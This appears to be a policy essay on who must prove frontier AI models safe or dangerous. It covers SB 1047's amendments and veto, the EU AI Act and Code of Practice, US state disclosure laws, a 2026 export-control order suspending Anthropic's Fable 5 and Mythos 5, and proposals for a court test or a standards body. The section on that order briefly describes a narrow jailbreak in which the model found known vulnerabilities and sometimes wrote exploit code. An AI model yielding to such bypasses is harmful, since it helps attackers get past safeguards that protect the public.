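A government can impose a burden of proof on every developer, which no company's policy can do. To work, the law has to settle who supplies the evidence, how strong it must be, who judges it, and what happens if it is inconclusive. In 2024, California's legislature tried several different answers in a single bill, which never became law.

### How SB 1047 changed

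State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on 7 February 2024. As introduced, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and others of similar ability. Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To do so, the developer had to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

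Under the bill, a model had a hazardous capability if it could enable a severe harm that would be significantly harder to cause without it, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out, so a developer could not rely on weak elicitation.

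The developer itself judged the evidence and certified its conclusion to a new state office under penalty of perjury. If it could not exclude a hazardous capability, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, write a detailed safety protocol and test the model after training. It could still release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an "unreasonable risk" remained that someone would use the model to cause a critical harm.

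The bill therefore required developers to take precautions unless they could rule out a dangerous capability, but failing to rule one out did not by itself oblige them to stop. A developer whose latest model might help a novice make a virus could hardly have ruled this out, since Hong and colleagues' trial tested only older models and did not exclude a doubling of the success rate. The developer would have had to add safeguards, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and could then have gone ahead.

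The first version also dealt indirectly with evaluation lag. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored a foreseeable weakness in its tests, and a weakness was foreseeable once another leading developer or a body such as the US AI Safety Institute had identified it. Anthropic has since written that its quick biology tests no longer support a strong argument that risk is low. Under this rule, that admission would have made it hard for any rival to base a determination on similar tests.

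Amendments in April renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" in the bill, now titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The test was the same, but developers no longer had to apply it and could accept the duties instead.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), describes a version in which the duties applied to every covered model, though the bill now covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, and some models built from them. The developer's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2028, the developer would also need a certificate from an accredited auditor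 before release. The committee denied that this amounted to a licensing regime and called the risk assessments the "bare minimum" that Californians should expect.

Dropping the exemption made the bill rely less on tests meant to prove a negative, because a null result could no longer free a developer from its duties. The disadvantage was that a developer gained nothing from having excellent evidence of harmlessness.

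The most important change came in August, when "reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care". In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin defines reasonable care as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, and notes that it is the most common standard in existing liability law. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Under the new standard, compliance depends on how the developer behaved rather than on what the evidence shows about the model. A developer that ran the best available tests, got an inconclusive result and added sensible safeguards might well have taken reasonable care, even though it could not have given much assurance.

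The August amendments also removed the penalty of perjury and dropped the planned state office. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.

The bill that the California Legislature passed required a developer to assess whether its model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of one. An independent auditor would check its compliance every year from 2026. But the attorney general would enforce these rules through civil lawsuits, in which the side that sues normally has to prove its case. The penalty for a first violation could be up to 10% of the price of the computing power used to train the model, or up to $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million.

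Under the bill, a court judging a developer's care could consider whether the developer's safety protocol was better or worse than those of comparable companies, though this factor was not decisive. The comparison gives judges a benchmark when the science is unsettled, but if every company tested badly, none would look careless by comparison.

Within seven months, the burden of proof had moved from the developer to the state. The developer originally had to rule out a danger to escape the duties, but now the state had to prove a lack of care or an unreasonable risk.

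Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also thought it unreasonable to apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

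This sounds like a rule-in standard, though Newsom rejected the strictest form. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but did not specify what the analysis would have to show. His objection to a size threshold would be reasonable if the bill had used size to measure danger, but SB 1047 used it only to decide who had to investigate the actual risk. His stronger point is that the bill would not have required anyone to investigate a small, specialised biology model.

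### The European presumption

The European Union had already adopted a threshold of this kind, set at a tenth of the one in SB 1047. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That presumption puts the model in the class of models with systemic risk.

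The provider, usually the developer, has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the classification stands. The provider carries the burden of proof, and inconclusive evidence counts against it.

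Suppose a company's expensive training run produces a model no better than those of several years earlier. The company might succeed by submitting test scores that place the model far behind the leaders. A company with one of the most capable models in the world is much less likely to succeed, even if its biology tests found nothing dangerous.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company can calculate it before the model exists, which is an advantage over capability tests. Evaluation lag therefore does not affect who carries the duties. However, better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computation. The Act allows the Commission to designate a model below the threshold, but the Commission then has to justify the designation, using criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users.

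A provider can still market a model with this classification, but must test it (including with adversarial attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

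The stricter rule about release is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which providers may sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code's safety chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

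Before a signatory accepts one of these risks, it has to go through several steps:

1. It defines measurable risk tiers, usually in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. If tiers do not suit the risk, it uses other criteria.
2. It explains why a model that meets the criteria poses an acceptable risk.
3. It compares the model with the criteria and leaves a safety margin.
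4. It goes ahead only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model, and assesses the risk again.

The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, capability gains after testing, and safeguards that work less well than expected. This requirement is the clearest legal recognition that these problems make null results unreliable. A developer whose tests fell just short of showing uplift for novices could not treat that result as final.

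The signatory also tells the Commission's AI Office, in a report, why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. The report is much like a safety case.

This is formally a rule-out standard, since a company that cannot find the risk acceptable may not proceed, but its strictness depends on criteria that the company chooses. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a number for acceptable risk, and the AI Office does not have to approve a model before its release. A provider that chose lenient tiers could pass its own test, and the Commission would then have to challenge that choice. A company that has not signed the Code must still satisfy the Act, but it can propose another way to comply.

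### Disclosure and audits in the American states

A year after his veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, according to a November review of American law by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of those risks.

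SB 53 does not require a developer to show that its model is safe, and it does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer that honestly reports it cannot tell whether its model would help a novice make a virus has done what the law requires and may release the model.

Beyond disclosure, California's law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company's voluntary threshold can therefore become a legal duty. The state can enforce a promise to withhold any model the company cannot clear, but if the company promises only to assess the risk and publish the result, that is all the state can enforce. This gives cautious companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. A company may also revise its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

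New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law, though developers must report incidents sooner, within 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance, which Tam notes will begin in 2028. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised or left out an unfavourable result, which makes the published evidence more trustworthy. But these audits don't assess the model itself, so a company could carry out every step of a weak plan and still receive a clean report.

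These laws address only the argument that developers should supply evidence because they have the best access to it. They require companies to produce information without specifying what should follow from it. This is close to what Casper and colleagues recommended as a first step, and it helps anyone who later has to prove a danger. But when the evidence on a model is inconclusive, all three states let the developer decide whether to release it.

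### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the federal government took a model off the market using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, rather than any of these laws. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some of those safeguards lifted.

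The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched off both models for everyone to ensure it complied. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

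Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that the government had given only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak, in which someone asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

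Other accounts make the finding sound somewhat more serious. TechCentral, a South African technology publication, reports that Amazon researchers found the technique and that in one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Cyber Security News (2026) traces the order to concerns raised by Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers.

Anthropic made three objections. First, it argued that the jailbreak provided little uplift, because other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without one. Second, it argued that a narrow jailbreak, which works only in specific circumstances, is very different from a universal one. The American government, Britain's AISI and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Third, Anthropic suspected that no company could make a model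 perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

The third objection is the strongest, because a standard that no product can meet is effectively a ban. The objection about uplift holds if the demonstration was typical of what the technique could do. But the technique may also work on more dangerous tasks, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. A government that learned of a bypass within days of the launch had some reason to ask what else the testers had missed.

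The remedy is harder to defend. An American attacker could have used the same jailbreak, so an order against foreign nationals did not match the stated worry. The order stopped everyone only because Anthropic could not, or would not, separate its users by nationality overnight.

The government restored access in stages. It first let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes these as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence.

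In the meantime, Anthropic had added a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

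Blocking one technique does not show that no others work, so the government accepted far less than proof that nobody could get past the safeguards, even though a single bypass had been enough for the order. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong as well, it is hard to tell from the public record which evidence changed the decision.

Politics may have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a report that Amodei resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. This does not show that the security concern was insincere, but without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether the same evidence would have led to the same order against a company on better terms with the government.

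### Approval without a published standard

Dean Ball, a former White House official who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, wrote about this problem in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* while the restrictions were still in place. The essay carries a note that it does not represent OpenAI's views. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Ball argues that the programme was voluntary only in name, and that it had created a licensing system in which nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence.

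From this he concludes that the government will refuse any company's request to release a model as capable as Mythos until some standard gives officials confidence that such models are safe. He adds that OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

The reasoning is sound as an account of incentives. A developer cannot meet a burden of proof without knowing what would meet it, and an official takes the blame if an approved model causes harm but faces few consequences for a delay. Officials will therefore tend to act on a loss ratio that treats releasing a dangerous model as even worse, relative to restricting a safe one, than it is for society.

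It was too strong as a prediction, because the government lifted the order against Fable 5 within days, after a negotiation that TechCentral says Anthropic described as having no rules, protocol or playbook. The government refused at first, then bargained. Bargaining may be quicker than waiting for a standard, but the next company can learn very little from it.

Ball also doubts that the government could write a good standard soon. CAISI had reportedly spent much of the period under an order to stop work, and its new head, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job within days. A standard published immediately might be out of date by September. Ball adds that companies recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale and learn from large numbers of real users how to improve safeguards.

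That last argument works well for small, reversible harms, such as a filter that blocks too much ordinary code, but it is weak for the novice's virus, where the first failure anyone learns from could be an epidemic. Ball calls the administration's concern about such risks legitimate and regrets that officials had spent the previous year playing it down.

### A judge or a standards body

Anthropic responded to the June order with a draft federal law that would put the burden of proof on the government, and shared it with members of Congress in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the underlying framework covers developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect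 whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model.

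If the judge found the evidence inconclusive, the government would lose and the model would stay available. An order like the one against Fable 5 would almost certainly fail this test on the evidence that Anthropic described in June. The government would at least have had to show a judge any further evidence from the National Security Agency.

This is a rule-in standard, but it is milder than a demand for proof of harm, because a foreseeable risk need not have caused any damage yet. Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading companies have recently disclosed did $1 billion of damage or caused widespread deaths. Under the draft, the government could still win a case about a future attack.

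The published descriptions do not state how likely harm must be to count as a "risk". On Righetti's central estimates, AI that greatly widened access to virus-making would cause about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. If a new model had a 5% chance of having that effect, the expected toll would be 600 deaths a year, well above 50, yet the chance of an epidemic in any one year would still be tiny. A judge who looked at expected deaths could halt the model, while one who asked whether more than 50 people would probably die soon would have to leave it on sale. How the draft applies to the threats that worry people most therefore depends on which reading a court adopts.

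The draft partly makes up for the government's poorer access to evidence. Outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review each developer and its models and have 72 hours to report an "imminent enumerated risk". This helps if the evaluators find something, but not if their tests are inconclusive.

A company that might face such a lawsuit has an interest in making it hard to win. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a spokesperson says the proposal would allow the government to "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". It would, and present law has no dedicated procedure for this. But the draft would also close off the other federal routes and override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to TechCentral, Amodei had called in a June essay for a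 federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, similar to the one that regulates aviation. An aviation regulator can usually ground an aircraft without first persuading a judge.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, would have the decision made before release instead. In July he proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. It would test frontier models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception.

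At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, regardless of where it was made or whether people could download it. This second stage would put the burden of proof on the developer, though the body would still have to decide whether an inconclusive test counts as a pass.

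Thirty days is enough for an evaluation like METR's, but not for a trial like the one with novices, whose laboratory work alone took eight weeks. The body would have to judge biological risk mostly from quick tests and expert attacks, or start its trials long before a company asked to release anything.

TechCentral suggests that the plan would have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol and dealt with later flaws through an orderly repair process. The repair process is the real improvement, because the American government had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and this did not prevent the order. The two sides had not agreed on which results would justify a recall. Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

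The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed Hassabis's plan. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was more sceptical. He noted that comparable international bodies worked because ignoring them carried real penalties, and that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". The plan also does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

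### Where the law stood at the end of 2026

The table shows who must prove what under each law, order and proposal. "Release" means that the developer may put its model on the market if the evidence is inconclusive.

| Rule and status | Who carries the burden | Standard | Before whom | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced (later amended) | Developer, to escape the duties | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | The developer itself, which certifies the result to the state | Release with safeguards, unless the risk is unreasonable |
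| SB 1047 as passed (vetoed in 2024) | State attorney general | Lack of reasonable care, or an unreasonable risk | Civil court | Release |
| EU presumption of systemic risk (in force) | Provider above 10^25 operations | Sufficiently substantiated arguments that the model poses no systemic risk | European Commission | Release, with extra duties |
| EU Code of Practice (in use, voluntary) | Signatory | Acceptable risk by its own criteria, with a safety margin | The signatory, supervised by the AI Office | No release until the signatory finds the risk acceptable |
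| SB 53 (in force), RAISE Act (from January 2027) and SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | Compliance with duties to disclose, report or undergo audits | State authorities, and auditors in Illinois | Release |
| Fable 5 order (withdrawn on 30 June 2026) | Anthropic, in practice | None published | Commerce Department | Access stays suspended |
| Anthropic's draft bill (not law) | Commerce Department | Foreseeable, near-term risk of severe harm | Federal judge | Release |
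| Hassabis's plan, mandatory stage (proposal only) | Developer | A pass in the body's tests | Standards body | Probably no release |

No American statute in the table requires a developer to hold back a model because the evidence is inconclusive. Tam reports that federal policy still relied mainly on voluntary safeguards in November, including the accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, evaluations before deployment or a way to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law. In early November, Anthropic's text was still a private draft, one of several competing proposals.

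Hassabis wanted his standards body running before the end of 2026. The joint body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan for early 2027 would have no power of its own to keep a model off the market. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

Yet the government can still use the export-control power it used in June. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called it "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any laboratory that became inconvenient. An American developer with inconclusive tests is therefore free to release its model by default, but the Commerce Department can take away that freedom overnight and has not published what evidence would change its decision.
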